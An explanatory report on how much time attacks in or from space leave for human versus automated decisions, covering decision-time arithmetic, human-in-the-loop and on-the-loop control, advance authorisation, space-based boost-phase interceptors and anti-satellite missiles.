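# Human and automated decisions in defence against a large-scale attack in or from space

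## How a defence reaches a decision and where the time goes

Armed forces depend on satellites for communication, navigation, missile warning and targeting, and the long-range missiles of several countries cross space on their way to the ground. Defending against an attack in or from space means protecting those satellites and stopping those missiles. In both cases, sensors detect something, a person or a computer works out what it is, and a response has to start early enough to matter. Some attacks leave a person several minutes to think, while others are over before anyone could finish reading a warning. A defender can respond to the fast ones in time only by letting a machine act on rules that people wrote earlier, so the argument over how much to automate starts with how much time an attack allows.

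### What a large attack could consist of

Nobody has yet mounted a large-scale attack in space, so any description of one is an inference from the weapons that countries own, test or seem to be developing. Missiles are the most numerous of these weapons. US intelligence agencies expect the number of missiles that threaten US territory to grow from more than 3,000 today to more than 16,000 by 2035 (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026).

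Most of those 16,000 missiles would never coast through space. *Golden Dome for America* (2025), a one-page chart from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), breaks the threat down by type, and its entries add up to about the same totals. About 10,000 of the missiles it lists for 2035 are cruise missiles, which stay in the atmosphere. Another 5,000 are hypersonic weapons, which a rocket accelerates before they manoeuvre, largely within the atmosphere. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and submarine-launched ballistic missiles together number roughly 1,500, about a tenth of the total, though each can release several warheads and decoys. DIA still expects traditional ballistic missiles to remain the primary threat.

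A few of the ICBMs would be fractional orbital bombardment systems, which put their payload into a low orbit and bring it down before it completes a full circle. DIA expects China to have 60 of these by 2035 and Russia fewer than 12. On the usual route, their flight time is much shorter than an ordinary ICBM's. They can also take the longer route over the South Pole to avoid early-warning systems.

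The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, current as of July 2026, describes China's and Russia's weapons against satellites. China destroyed a defunct weather satellite with a ground-launched missile in 2007 and now has an operational system for attacking targets in low Earth orbit. Russia destroyed a satellite in a similar way in 2021, leaving 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. Both countries manoeuvre satellites close to other satellites; in May 2026 Russia moved four military satellites near a Western commercial radar satellite whose images Ukraine uses. Both also jam satellite signals and have ground-based lasers that can blind satellite sensors. Russia is also developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, which could threaten every satellite at once. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) told senators as Director of National Intelligence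 that this weapon was the greatest single threat to the world's space systems.

A Space Force document naturally leaves out American weapons. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) ranks the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals as the three most significant. The article draws on the Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026), an independent survey of 13 countries, which adds cyberattack to the list of methods. The survey also finds that countries are using only non-destructive methods, such as jamming, in current wars, so the evidence on destructive methods comes from tests.

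### From detection to effect

The kill chain is the standard military list of steps from noticing a target to hitting it. Sandboxx's *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries* gives the six American steps: find, fix (establish the exact position), track, target (choose the weapon and the moment), engage, and assess. An article in War on the Rocks recommended the same six to a future space force. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), a US think tank, lists a similar sequence of tasks for missile defence, including discrimination, which means telling a warhead from the decoys and debris around it.

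None of these lists includes permission as a separate step. With it added, the sequence is detect, track, identify, authorise, act, take effect. An infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust of a rocket, or a radar picks up an object. Repeated measurements then give its course, and a longer track allows a more precise forecast of where it is going. Someone has to establish what the object is, whose it is and whether it is hostile. A person with the authority to do so then permits a response, either at the time or through a rule approved earlier. The order goes out and the response begins, but it takes time to work because an interceptor has to fly to its target and a satellite has to drift clear of its old path.

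It is hard to identify a threat in orbit because a satellite's intention is difficult to judge from its movements. In *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), an event published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the analyst Clayton Swope argued that nearness alone is a poor sign of danger. Satellites of one country circling each other look like a test. He worries more about a satellite that shares the orbital plane of another country's satellite, because it would need little fuel to approach and most satellites in low orbit have no reason to be there. Even so, he said, much of this activity may be just technology testing. Better sensors would measure the orbit more precisely but would not show what the satellite's operator intends.

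The later stages can fail when the early ones work. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, write from the industry side and in favour of Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield. They collect three cases from nearer the ground:

- In December 2023 drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 nights in a row. The base detected them, but it could not establish their intent and nobody there held the authority to act.
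- In January 2024 an attack drone reached Tower 22, a US post in Jordan, while a friendly drone was returning. No interceptor was fired, and three soldiers died.
- In the Red Sea, US warships stopped hundreds of Houthi drones with interceptors that cost a hundred times as much as their targets.

Langley is the most instructive case because it differs from the others. The defence had seventeen nights, which is a very long time in this subject, and the extra time did not help.

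### Decision time

The time that remains for identifying and authorising is the decision time:

decision time = attack duration − (detection + tracking + communication + the response's own working time)

Identification and authorisation have to fit in the time that remains, so they are not among the subtracted terms. For an ICBM, Fox News' *New missile defense tech destroys incoming nukes faster* puts the whole window at 20 to 30 minutes, which is roughly right for the flight. Commanders have much less time than that to decide. Orbital bombardment can reduce the time further, because a direct route shortens the attack and a route over the South Pole delays detection.

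"Attack duration" ends at the last moment when the response still helps, which can be well before impact. For example, an interceptor that must hit a missile while the missile's engines are burning has only a few minutes to do so.

In an example with invented figures, a weapon takes ten minutes to reach a satellite, and the satellite needs seven and a half minutes of thrust and drift to get clear.

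| | People on the ground decide | A rule on board decides |
|---|---|---|
| Attack duration | 600 | 600 |
| Detection | 60 | 60 |
| Tracking | 120 | 60 |
| Communication | 20 | 0 |
| Response's working time | 450 | 450 |
| Decision time | −50 | 30 |

If people on the ground made the decision, they would be 50 seconds late even if they chose instantly. Only a computer following a rule set in advance could still act in time. In this example, the computer is on the satellite and uses the satellite's own sensors, so no signals have to travel to the ground and back, and it tracks the object for only half as long. That leaves it 30 seconds, which is ample. The shorter tracking makes the forecast of where the object is heading less precise, and increases the risk of responding to something that was never a weapon.

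If the sum had stayed negative on board as well, no reaction would have arrived in time. The defender would have had to rely on measures taken before the attack, such as shielding, spare satellites and orbit changes at irregular intervals.

The formula is a little pessimistic because the stages overlap in practice. Operators can begin to assess an object while the radar is still refining its estimate of the object's course. But they then start with the poorest data and may have to revise their assessment partway through.

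### Too many tracks

A defence can have enough time to decide about any single missile and still fail because there are too many of them. In another invented example, a raid produces 300 tracks, each track needs 10 seconds of a person's attention, and five operators share the work. They would need 300 × 10 ÷ 5 = 600 seconds to judge every track, but they have only two minutes. In that time they can judge 60 tracks, which leaves 240 unexamined.

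On paper, the defence could solve this with 25 operators or by allowing two seconds per track. But an operator can exercise very little judgement in two seconds. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons as saying that an operator who only presses a button by reflex to approve the machine's recommendations exercises little, if any, judgement over the use of force.

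Adding operators raises a different problem, because the decisions depend on one another. Gopalaswamy and Dant describe the task as deciding which interceptor to send at which missile, which missiles to leave for later layers of the defence, and which apparent launches are decoys or debris. Twenty-five people with twelve tracks each could easily send two interceptors at one missile and none at another.

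A commander could also approve engaging the whole raid at once, with an order to fire at everything that fits a certain description. This is quick, and sensible in many situations, but the commander then approves only a rule and leaves the individual shots to the machine.

An attacker can exploit this limit. ODNI considers it almost certain that the militaries of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan will plan to pair their best missiles with cheap, expendable systems to strain US defences. The cheap systems would use up operators' attention as well as interceptors.

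### Signals, ground stations and people

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so their travel time adds little delay to most of the decisions discussed here. A signal takes about two thousandths of a second to reach a satellite 500 km overhead, and about an eighth of a second to reach geostationary orbit, or a quarter of a second there and back. Processing and relays add to this. Delays blamed on "communication" can also have quite different causes.

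Waiting for contact with a satellite can account for much of the delay. A satellite at 500 km circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, and is above a given ground station's horizon for less than twelve minutes of that time. Because the Earth rotates, the satellite may not pass within view of the station at all on its next few orbits. An operator with one station might therefore have an order ready but be unable to send it for an hour or more. More ground stations, relay satellites and links between satellites can shorten the wait. Satellites in geostationary orbit avoid it because they stay in view of their station.

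Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*, give the delays and the gaps as two of the reasons for putting more automation on board. Their scale has six levels. At Level 0 the ground commands everything, except that the spacecraft can put itself into a safe mode when something goes wrong. Level 2 software can forecast a risk and propose a remedy, but the ground has to start it. Level 3 is the first at which the spacecraft may carry out its own plan against a fault or a risk without asking, though it still submits larger changes to its mission for approval. A satellite would need to be at Level 3 or above to dodge a weapon without first waiting for a ground station.

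The rest of the time goes to people looking at the evidence, questioning it, asking a colleague, reaching whoever holds the authority and getting an answer. Better antennas do not shorten these steps, so a defence with continuous contact and a link delay of a quarter of a second can still spend four minutes trying to reach the general who has the authority to decide.

### Who decides, and when

A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves that particular action. A system with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A system with a human out of the loop acts by itself, and no person can intervene in time.

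Suppose a supervisor needs eight seconds to notice what a system is about to do, understand it and press cancel, but the system fires after three. The console has a cancel button and the manual describes a human on the loop, but in that engagement the human is out of the loop because they can't cancel in time. The same machine and crew can therefore change category depending on the speed of the attack. The deputy commander of US Space Command has said that the speed of decisions will require more than a man in the loop, and perhaps a man on the loop, according to The War Zone's *U.S. must fuse missile warning and defense to defeat future threats*. Whether that person could really supervise the system would depend on how much time they had to intervene.

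People can also decide before the attack, through advance authorisation, that a machine may respond in stated ways under stated conditions. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, develops a version called an advance control directive, modelled on the medical directive in which patients settle how doctors should treat them once they can no longer speak for themselves. She observes that training can speed up reflexes but not deliberation. She argues that if a fast system leaves no time to deliberate during the fight, people with the proper authority should deliberate earlier, without time pressure and with experts at hand. They would first work with the system in exercises and simulations. For a very fast system, the simulation would run slowly enough for them to go through every decision. For a swarm of machines acting at once, they would run the simulation at full speed against many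 risks and study the spread of results before writing the swarm's limits.

Devitt leaves open whether such systems behave predictably enough for this, and she does not draft the legal conditions. The medical comparison is also imperfect, because a patient consents to what happens to their own body, whereas a military directive mostly affects other people, who have not consented. An enemy may also try to create a situation that the directive did not foresee, which no one in a hospital is trying to do.

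Armed forces already use simpler forms of advance permission. In U.S. Air Force doctrine, all rules of engagement (the standing orders on when forces may fire) include the right of self-defence. Further instructions determine whether that right extends to defending others. If the same approach were applied in orbit, someone would have to decide in advance whether a satellite may protect its neighbour as well as itself.

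Gopalaswamy and Dant point to Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds without human involvement. This is possible because people wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. Gopalaswamy and Dant want the same discipline for interceptors in orbit. It may carry over, but the stakes are higher for an interceptor launched in error than for a false siren, which sends people to a shelter for a while.

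### What a mistake costs

A defender can respond in three ways, and the consequences of a mistake differ greatly among them. A protective response shields the defender's satellite, for instance by closing a shutter or changing orbit. Interception destroys or disables the incoming weapon. Retaliation strikes the attacker's forces or territory.

An unnecessary protective response makes a satellite miss some pictures or use fuel that would have kept it working longer. That is usually tolerable, but an opponent who learns that a shutter closes at every flash can easily blind the satellite at will. A mistaken interception uses up one of a limited supply of interceptors. If the target was a harmless satellite or a civilian launch, the defender has also destroyed another country's property, perhaps killed a crew, and perhaps started the war it was guarding against. The debris can stay in orbit for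 years. The Secure World Foundation counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from the weapon tests of four countries, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. Mistaken retaliation kills people in a country that had not attacked.

A simple inequality shows how this affects the evidence a defender should demand. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, B the harm that the response prevents if it is, and C the harm that the response does if it is not. Responding is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C ÷ (B + C). With invented values, if closing a shutter prevents 99 units of harm in a real attack and does 1 unit of harm in a false alarm, the shutter should close when the probability of attack is above 1 per cent. Retaliation does not stop weapons already on their way, so its B is small, while its C is vast; with B = 1 and C = 99, the threshold is 99 per cent. Nobody can measure these quantities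 properly, and deterrence complicates B, since the threat of retaliation may prevent an attack that retaliation itself would come too late to stop. Even so, the less harm a mistaken response would do, the weaker the evidence on which a machine can reasonably act.

The responses also have different deadlines. Shielding and interception have to work before the attack ends. Retaliation can wait until after impact if the forces and someone with authority over them survive. Therefore retaliation, where errors do the most harm, has the least need to be automated for speed, unless leaders fear losing their forces in the initial attack.

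### Automation without learning

None of this requires artificial intelligence in the current sense. Firlej and Taeihagh report that the literature commonly uses "automatic" for a simple mechanical reaction, "automated" for a more complex system that follows rules, and "autonomous" for a machine with some ability to learn. They add that real machines lie along a spectrum, and that a machine can be independent in one function and dependent in another. For example, the SGR-1, a South Korean sentry gun, finds targets with motion detectors but does not fire by itself.

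US military policy, as quoted by Devitt, instead defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can override it. The weapon does not have to be capable of learning. A weapon that follows a fixed list of conditions can therefore be autonomous under US policy even if it is only automated in the academic sense.

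Spacecraft have run on fixed rules since the early years of spaceflight. Baker and Phillips mention satellites that turn towards the sun when their power drops below a set level. People can read, test and argue about a rule like that beforehand, which is much harder with a system that has learned its behaviour from data. But an opponent may be able to work the rule out too. Gopalaswamy and Dant ask what happens once an adversary has learned which signs make a defence switch to automatic operation, and they leave the answer to whoever writes the rules.

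## Shooting down missiles from orbit while their engines burn

A long-range missile is easiest to find in its first few minutes, the boost phase. Its engines produce a bright plume, and its warheads and decoys still sit together on top of one rocket, so a single hit can keep all of them from their targets. Once the engines stop, the warheads coast through space for 20 minutes or more. A light decoy follows the same path there as a heavy warhead, and telling them apart remains an unsolved problem. A defence that strikes during the boost phase avoids this problem, but it has very little time and its interceptors must already be close. For launches from deep inside Russia or China, that means keeping interceptors in orbit, which is one of the aims of Golden Dome.

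Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, calculated how much time such a defence would leave for a decision, and how much heavier the satellites would have to be to allow time for one. Wright, who is based at MIT's Laboratory for Nuclear Security and Policy, used as his test case Brilliant Swarms, a proposal by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton for 1,000 to 2,000 small satellites that would destroy missiles by running into them. His only sources on the proposal were the company's website and a March 2025 press conference, and the company told him that some details might change, so his results apply to a type of system and not to a finished design. Booz Allen has since received a contract for a prototype, according to Exterra JSC's *Space-Based Interceptor Prototype Contract Awarded Under Golden Dome Initiative*.

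### 130 seconds to decide and fly

The missile in Wright's main example burns solid fuel and has a range of 10,000 km. That is a fair choice of opponent. Booz Allen's *Brilliant Swarms Is a Space-Based Missile Defense System* presents the system as an answer to China and Russia, whose solid-fuel missiles burn for about three minutes, and North Korea now has a solid-fuel missile too, the Hwasong-18. The engagement would run like this:

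| Seconds after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 | Warning satellites can reliably detect the missile, at an altitude of about 7 km |
| 45 | The defence has its first firing solution: which interceptor to send, and where |
| 75 | The interceptor leaves, if the defence has allowed 30 seconds for a decision |
| 175 | Last moment at which a hit is useful |
| 180 | The engines burn out, at an altitude of about 200 km |

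The decision and the interceptor's flight must both fit into the 175 − 45 = 130 seconds between the firing solution and the last useful hit. A faster interceptor spends less of that time in flight, so engineers can leave more time for the decision by giving the interceptor more propellant.

Even 130 seconds overstates the time available. A missile that loses thrust five seconds before its engines would have burned out still flies about 7,500 km, and one launched from North Korea would have to lose thrust about twelve seconds early to fall short of Alaska. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of defences against North Korean missiles, subtracts 10 seconds from the time available to defend cities in the northern United States and 20 seconds for Alaska.

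### What a 30-second decision would weigh

A space-based interceptor has a kill vehicle, which steers itself into the target, and a booster rocket, which pushes the kill vehicle out of orbit towards the target. A support unit supplies power and shelter until the booster fires, then stays in orbit. Wright estimates that the kill vehicle has 30 kg of equipment but weighs 95 kg with fuel and tanks, because it needs fuel to keep correcting its course towards a target that is still accelerating.

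How fast the booster must push depends on the distance and the time. If it accelerates at a rate a up to a speed V and the kill vehicle then coasts, the distance covered in time t is

d = Vt − V² ÷ 2a

Wright sets a at 15 g, fifteen times the acceleration of gravity at the Earth's surface. For speeds above 3 km/s he assumes a two-stage booster, which gives an interceptor mass in kilograms of

M = 95 ÷ (1.1e^(−V/5.5) − 0.1)²

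with V in km/s. The 5.5 is twice the speed of the exhaust, and the 0.1 and 1.1 allow for tanks and structure that weigh a tenth as much as the propellant. The support unit adds another 40 per cent. Because of the exponential, a modest increase in speed can multiply the mass: a rocket has to lift the propellant that it will burn later.

The remaining number, the distance each interceptor has to reach, depends on how the satellites are arranged. Wright puts 2,000 of them in 20 near-polar orbits at an altitude of 300 km and requires them to cover every launch site north of about 25 degrees latitude. If they are evenly spaced, each interceptor has to reach about 510 km. Booz Allen's original plan put them in groups of five so that several could attack missiles launched together from one place. Because the groups are much further apart than evenly spaced satellites, each interceptor has to reach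 about 955 km.

| Arrangement and target | No decision time | 30 seconds of decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced, solid fuel | 4.4 km/s, 855 kg | 6.6 km/s, 2,490 kg |
| Groups of five, solid fuel | 9.9 km/s, 19,900 kg | Cannot reach the missile |
| Groups of five, liquid fuel | 4.2 km/s, 780 kg | 4.8 km/s, 1,030 kg |

With even spacing, allowing 30 seconds for a decision nearly triples the weight of each satellite. The total for all 2,000 rises from about 1,700 tonnes to about 5,000, an increase of more than 100 tonnes for every second of decision time. With groups of five, the same 30 seconds makes full coverage impossible. An interceptor accelerating at 15 g for the remaining 100 seconds would travel about 735 km, well short of the 955 km required, however much propellant it carried.

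Against a liquid-fuel missile that burns for five minutes, the delay adds only about a third to the weight, even with the satellites in groups. Both figures are probably somewhat low, because Wright's calculation starts counting 45 seconds after launch, and the American Physical Society expects a firing solution for a liquid-fuel missile only at about 65 seconds. Still, the difference between the fuels is large and the attacker chooses the fuel, so a constellation that gives its operators half a minute to decide against an older North Korean missile might give them no time against a newer one.

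Allowing the defence to hit the missile up to half a minute after burnout does not help much. With 30 seconds of decision time, the interceptor then has 135 seconds to fly, so an evenly spaced satellite needs to weigh only 745 kg. (The captions of the paper's tables mistakenly give the flight times for this phase in minutes instead of seconds.) But after burnout the warheads are moving fast enough to reach the United States, and missiles can release them within 10 to 20 seconds or sooner.

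All these satellites are far heavier than the 40 to 80 kg ones Booz Allen described, which would weigh less than the fuelled kill vehicle alone. Wright also tried a compromise of 240 kg. If its interceptor were fired immediately, it could protect a circle with a radius of 150 km around each satellite, and an evenly spaced constellation would cover 23 per cent of the sky at 45 degrees latitude. If the decision to fire took 30 seconds, the radius would fall to 100 km and, by the same geometry, the coverage to about 10 per cent. Wright regards partial coverage as no coverage, because anyone able to build a long-range missile could also track the satellites and launch through a gap. That is reasonable for a planned attack but too strong for an accidental launch, which nobody would have timed to pass through a gap.

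### Why a machine should also wait

A computer could fire at 45 seconds, but Wright argues that it usually should not. Between detection and the first firing solution, the missile moves less than 10 km, too little to identify its type or where it is heading. By 75 seconds it has travelled about 70 km and its first stage has burned out. The burnout confirms that the missile uses solid fuel, which gives a much better idea of how long the rest of the boost will last.

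An interceptor that leaves before then may be chasing a missile that threatens nobody, and the defence has very few other interceptors within reach. It may also be flying towards the wrong point. Correcting its course takes extra propellant, which offsets some of the weight saved by firing early. A fully automatic system would therefore also benefit from some of that time, so the extra 1,600 kg per satellite is not due only to keeping a person involved.

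Booz Allen's presenters appeared to disagree at their press conference, where, by Wright's account, they suggested that advanced tracking with AI would let the satellites fire very early. Booz Allen's *Brilliant Swarms* says the satellites would operate autonomously and track a threat much earlier than the current US defence does. Wright replies that firing so early is unlikely to be an effective strategy even if it is possible. The American Physical Society accepts that more sensors and machine learning might gain some time, though nobody has yet estimated how much.

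Better tracking would help. More sensors and better software can give a more accurate position and speed at 45 seconds, but they can't measure what the missile will do next. It can start in one direction and then turn in another, a manoeuvre known as a dog-leg, and its thrust varies in ways that even its builders do not fully control. Booz Allen would have to show how many seconds its tracking saves against such missiles, and neither of its pages gives a figure.

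### What earlier studies allowed for a decision

Barton, Falcone and colleagues (2004), in *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems*, revised a study that the society had released in 2003. They estimated that the first firing solution would come 45 to 65 seconds after launch, or later. For a chosen interceptor and base, they then calculated how many seconds would remain before the defence had to fire. With very fast interceptors near North Korea, it would have 30 to 40 seconds against a solid-fuel missile. Against a solid-fuel missile from Iran, it would have less than 10, which they considered unlikely to be enough for a working system. These times include communication delays, so less time would be available for the decision itself. They concluded that in most situations the decision to fire would have to be "almost automatic".

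The National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) likewise starts from the need to establish whether a launch is hostile. Its committee treated the first firing solution as the earliest sensible moment to commit an interceptor, and found that firing before then would be counterproductive. The committee advised the US government to stop spending on boost-phase systems of any kind and to concentrate on intercepting warheads in mid-flight, according to *Report recommends cost-effective plan to strengthen US defense against ballistic missile attacks* (2012).

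By 2025 the method had changed. The American Physical Society's newer study fixes the decision time first, at either zero or 30 seconds, and then counts the interceptors needed to have enough of them in range at any moment:

| Attack | No decision time | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One liquid-fuel missile | 400 | 500 |
| Ten liquid-fuel missiles | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One solid-fuel missile | 1,600 | 3,600 |
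| Ten solid-fuel missiles | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These figures are minimums because they assume every interceptor works and the attacker uses no countermeasures, and they leave out the defence of Alaska and northern cities. Frederick Lamb, who chaired the study, gave slightly higher numbers in his American Physical Society talk *The "Golden Dome"* (2026). With 30 seconds allowed for the decision, he put the requirement at 4,000 interceptors for one solid-fuel missile and 40,000 for ten. He added that a system would usually need at least those 30 seconds to determine whether the rocket was a missile on an attack path.

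To allow for decision time, the society adds more interceptors of the same design, while Wright makes each interceptor heavier rather than adding more. By either method, allowing half a minute to decide makes a defence against solid-fuel missiles two to three times as large. The two results are not fully independent, which weakens their agreement as evidence, because Wright takes his detection and tracking times from the society's studies and thanks Lamb for discussions. If those times are wrong, both results are wrong in the same direction. But an error of a few seconds would not remove the effect of decision time, which is large because so little of the 180 seconds is left.

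### Salvos and faster rockets

An attacker can make the problem harder by launching a salvo of missiles. Only a few interceptors are near a given launch site at any time, so the second or third missile may meet no defence. The American Physical Society estimates that it takes about 200 seconds for new satellites to move into the place of those that have fired. Missiles launched closer together than that count as a single attack, because they all face the same small group of interceptors.

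Trimble's *Booz Allen Proposes Brilliant Swarm Space-Based Interceptor System* describes a $25 billion constellation of 2,000 interceptors intended for salvos. The interceptors are grouped in fives for that purpose, but this leaves gaps so wide that only a 20-tonne satellite could cover them. Wright calculates that putting five interceptors at every point of the evenly spaced arrangement would take 10,000 satellites.

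An additional ICBM costs the attacker about $20 million, and the American Physical Society estimates that countering it could cost the defence a thousand times as much. That estimate uses old prices for launches and satellites. The society accepts that commercial prices might cut the defence's cost by a factor of ten or more, but after a tenfold cut the defence would still pay a hundred times as much as the attacker.

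Some rockets in a salvo might carry no warhead, and the defence could not distinguish them from real missiles before it had to commit its interceptors. Barton and colleagues found that there would be no time to see whether an interceptor had missed and then fire another. A rule to shoot at everything would therefore use up the interceptors on the attacker's cheapest rockets. A person given 30 seconds to decide would have little to add, because the evidence needed to identify the decoys would not be available yet.

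Attackers can also shorten the boost phase. Barton and colleagues considered boosts of 130 seconds well within existing technology, and thought that no interceptor rocket could realistically reach a missile that burned for two minutes or less. Wright's assumptions lead to a similar conclusion. A missile that burns for 130 seconds leaves 80 seconds between the first firing solution and the last useful hit. Even an interceptor that left at once could cover only about 470 km in that time at 15 g, and in the evenly spaced constellation it might have to cover more than 500 km. Wright also cites US Defense Department studies of boosters that burn out in under a minute, which would leave about 10 seconds, too little time for automation to help.

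Some existing missiles need to burn for less than the standard three minutes. Lamb pointed out in his talk that a missile from the nearest Russian base could reach Seattle with a burn of only 150 seconds.

### Firing at a peaceful launch

A rocket carrying a satellite can look much like an ICBM during its first minutes of flight. Barton and colleagues concluded that in many cases a defence could not tell the two apart in time, so it would have to shoot at every rocket that someone had not cleared as harmless before launch.

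That moves the human decision earlier, through an advance authorisation that specifies what the machine must not shoot. Governments and companies would have to announce their launches, and someone would have to check the announcements and enter them in the system. This would work well for a launch planned months ahead by a friendly country, but less well for a secret military satellite. An attacker could also exploit any such exception, for example by announcing a satellite launch and sending a missile instead.

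A mistake could be very serious. The path of a North Korean missile towards the United States crosses China, and the interception would happen hundreds of kilometres inside the Chinese border. The American Physical Society notes that the defence would have to send several, perhaps dozens, of interceptors over Chinese territory, and that any that missed would come down in China or Russia. It therefore wants the system to identify a threatening launch with very high confidence, which is hard to do when the system must fire almost automatically. Lamb also said in his talk that so much automation and so little time would increase the risk of firing by mistake.

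In peacetime, nearly every large rocket is carrying a satellite or flying a test, so the chance that an unknown one is an attack is very small. A rule to destroy unknown rockets could therefore be reckless in peacetime, even though a nuclear warhead could kill a million people. The same rule might be sensible during a war, after missiles have already landed. People would have to decide whether this rule applied, and they could do that hours or days ahead.

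Another possibility is to fire first and decide during the flight whether to hit the target. An interceptor launched at 45 seconds would take up to 130 more seconds to arrive, and its kill vehicle would receive new tracking data on the way. In principle, it could also receive an order to miss. Its supervisor would then have most of the flight to recognise a mistake, without the heavier booster that a delayed launch requires. This would spare a peaceful rocket, but the interceptor could not return to orbit, and its loss would leave a gap in the defence that an attacker could try to create on purpose. The steering problem would also remain, and China might not wait to see whether the approaching objects would miss.

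### What a person could judge in 30 seconds

The American Physical Society says the defence needs decision time to check whether the detected object is an ICBM, some other kind of missile or a deception. The time is also needed to resolve doubts about the defence's own sensors and interceptors, and to improve its estimate of the missile's type and path. Sensors and computers would do most of this work, and a person would mainly see the results.

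In that half-minute, a trained operator could probably answer a few prepared questions, such as whether the launch was announced, whether it came from a known missile field or a spaceport, whether it is the only one, and whether two separate sensors agree. The operator might also know something the software had not taken into account, such as that a sensor had been giving false readings all morning. This could be enough to stop an obvious mistake.

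The operator generally would not know where the missile was going, because it would still be in its boost phase. There would be no time to consult a senior commander, so the operator would already need authority to fire when the missile was launched. The information improves throughout the 30 seconds, and by the end the burnout of the first stage has shown what kind of missile it is. An operator who waited for the best evidence would therefore have only a few seconds to act on it.

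The decision could not take much longer. If it took a minute, an interceptor would have 70 seconds left to fly. Accelerating at 15 g, it could cover at most 360 km in that time, but interceptors in Wright's evenly spaced constellation need to cover 510 km. Allowing more time to decide would require more satellites, spaced closer together.

The system's designers also have to decide what happens when the operator doesn't respond. With a human in the loop, the interceptor stays in orbit unless the operator approves the shot, so a confused or distracted operator may let a nuclear missile through. With a human on the loop, it fires unless the operator stops it, and the same operator may let it destroy a rocket carrying a weather satellite or a crew. With 30 seconds to respond, operators would often fail to do so, and the default could therefore determine the outcome more often than the operator's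 judgement.

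## Missiles and manoeuvring satellites used against satellites

Interceptors in orbit can come under attack. Wright points out that an attacker could fire cheap short-range missiles at them before they pass over its launch sites, then send long-range missiles through the resulting gap in the defence. Such short-range missiles threaten any satellite in low orbit and arrive within minutes. A satellite used as a weapon may take weeks to get into position and then need only seconds to do its damage.

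### Minutes to low orbit, hours to geostationary orbit

China in 2007, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021 each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile from the ground. The heights of the three targets give a rough idea of how long such an attack lasts. A rocket that starts with just enough speed to reach a height h gets there in

t = √(2h ÷ g)

where g, the pull of gravity, averages about 9 m/s² over these heights.

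| Test | Height of the satellite | Time from the formula | Trackable debris |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2007 | about 865 km | 7.3 minutes | more than 3,000 pieces |
| India, 2019 | about 280 km | 4.2 minutes | just over 100 pieces |
| Russia, 2021 | about 480 km | 5.4 minutes | 1,500 pieces |

A real rocket loses time at the start while it builds up speed, but a powerful one can make up for this by still climbing fast when it hits the satellite. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said India's whole operation took three minutes. An attack on a satellite in low orbit therefore lasts between three and eight minutes.

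The Russian debris count comes from the US Space Force, and the other two come from the public US catalogue of objects in orbit. Pieces at 280 km soon fall back to Earth, while those at 865 km can stay in orbit for decades. US Space Command expected the hazard from the Russian test to last for years if not decades, according to Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Space Command Leader Concerned Russia Developing a Nuclear Anti-Satellite Weapon* (2026).

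A satellite at an altitude of 480 km travels about 7.6 km every second, so it is still some 2,500 km from the interception point when the missile is launched. Its operators may have no ground station in view of it at that moment. But they can predict when it will pass within reach of a known launch site, and a crew can be ready for those passes.

Geostationary satellites are much safer from missiles. A rocket whose path peaks at 36,000 km takes about four hours to get there, and the fuel-saving path that many communications satellites follow takes a little over five. No country has tested a missile against a satellite at that height. In 2013, however, China launched an object that peaked at 30,000 km, which by the same calculation took more than three hours. The U.S. Space Force says this may mean that China already has a basic weapon against satellites in higher orbits. Several hours is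 enough time to involve senior commanders or a president in the response. Tracking the weapon is harder, because its engines stop within minutes and sensors must then follow a small, cold object across tens of thousands of kilometres.

### What a dodge achieves

If a satellite at an altitude of 500 km fires its thrusters ten minutes before impact and changes its velocity by 1 m/s, it would, without gravity, end up 600 m from where it would otherwise have been. The equations for relative motion in orbit give similar distances: about 560 m for a sideways burn, 570 m for a burn along the direction of flight and 680 m for one straight up or down. A burn of 5 m/s moves the satellite about 3 km.

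Either burn would be more than enough to avoid a piece of debris, which cannot change course, but a homing weapon can follow the satellite. Wright notes that a kill vehicle needs thrusters capable of 15 g in its last ten seconds to hit a missile whose engines are burning. A weapon with acceleration a moves ½at² sideways in time t, so at 15 g it covers 600 m in less than three seconds. A weapon meant for satellites could have much weaker thrusters, since satellites barely accelerate, but even at 1 g it would need only 11 seconds. To have that much time, it would have to spot the satellite from about 85 km away.

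Ten minutes is also more warning than the three tests would have given. In the next example, the attack lasts 327 seconds, as calculated from the formula for the Russian test. Detection takes 30 seconds and tracking takes 60, which leaves 237 seconds. The 80 seconds allowed for people is an invented figure.

| | People on the ground decide | A rule on board decides |
|---|---|---|
| Communication and decision | 80 s | 0 s |
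| Time left to drift | 157 s | 237 s |
| Shift from a 1 m/s burn | 157 m | 237 m |
| Time a 15 g weapon needs to correct | 1.5 s | 1.8 s |

Each second that people spend deciding reduces the distance the satellite moves by one metre for every metre per second of burn. Automating the decision moves the satellite another 80 m, but the attacker needs only an extra third of a second to make up the difference, so automation hardly matters against a good homing weapon. It would matter more against a crude weapon that detects its target late or carries little fuel.

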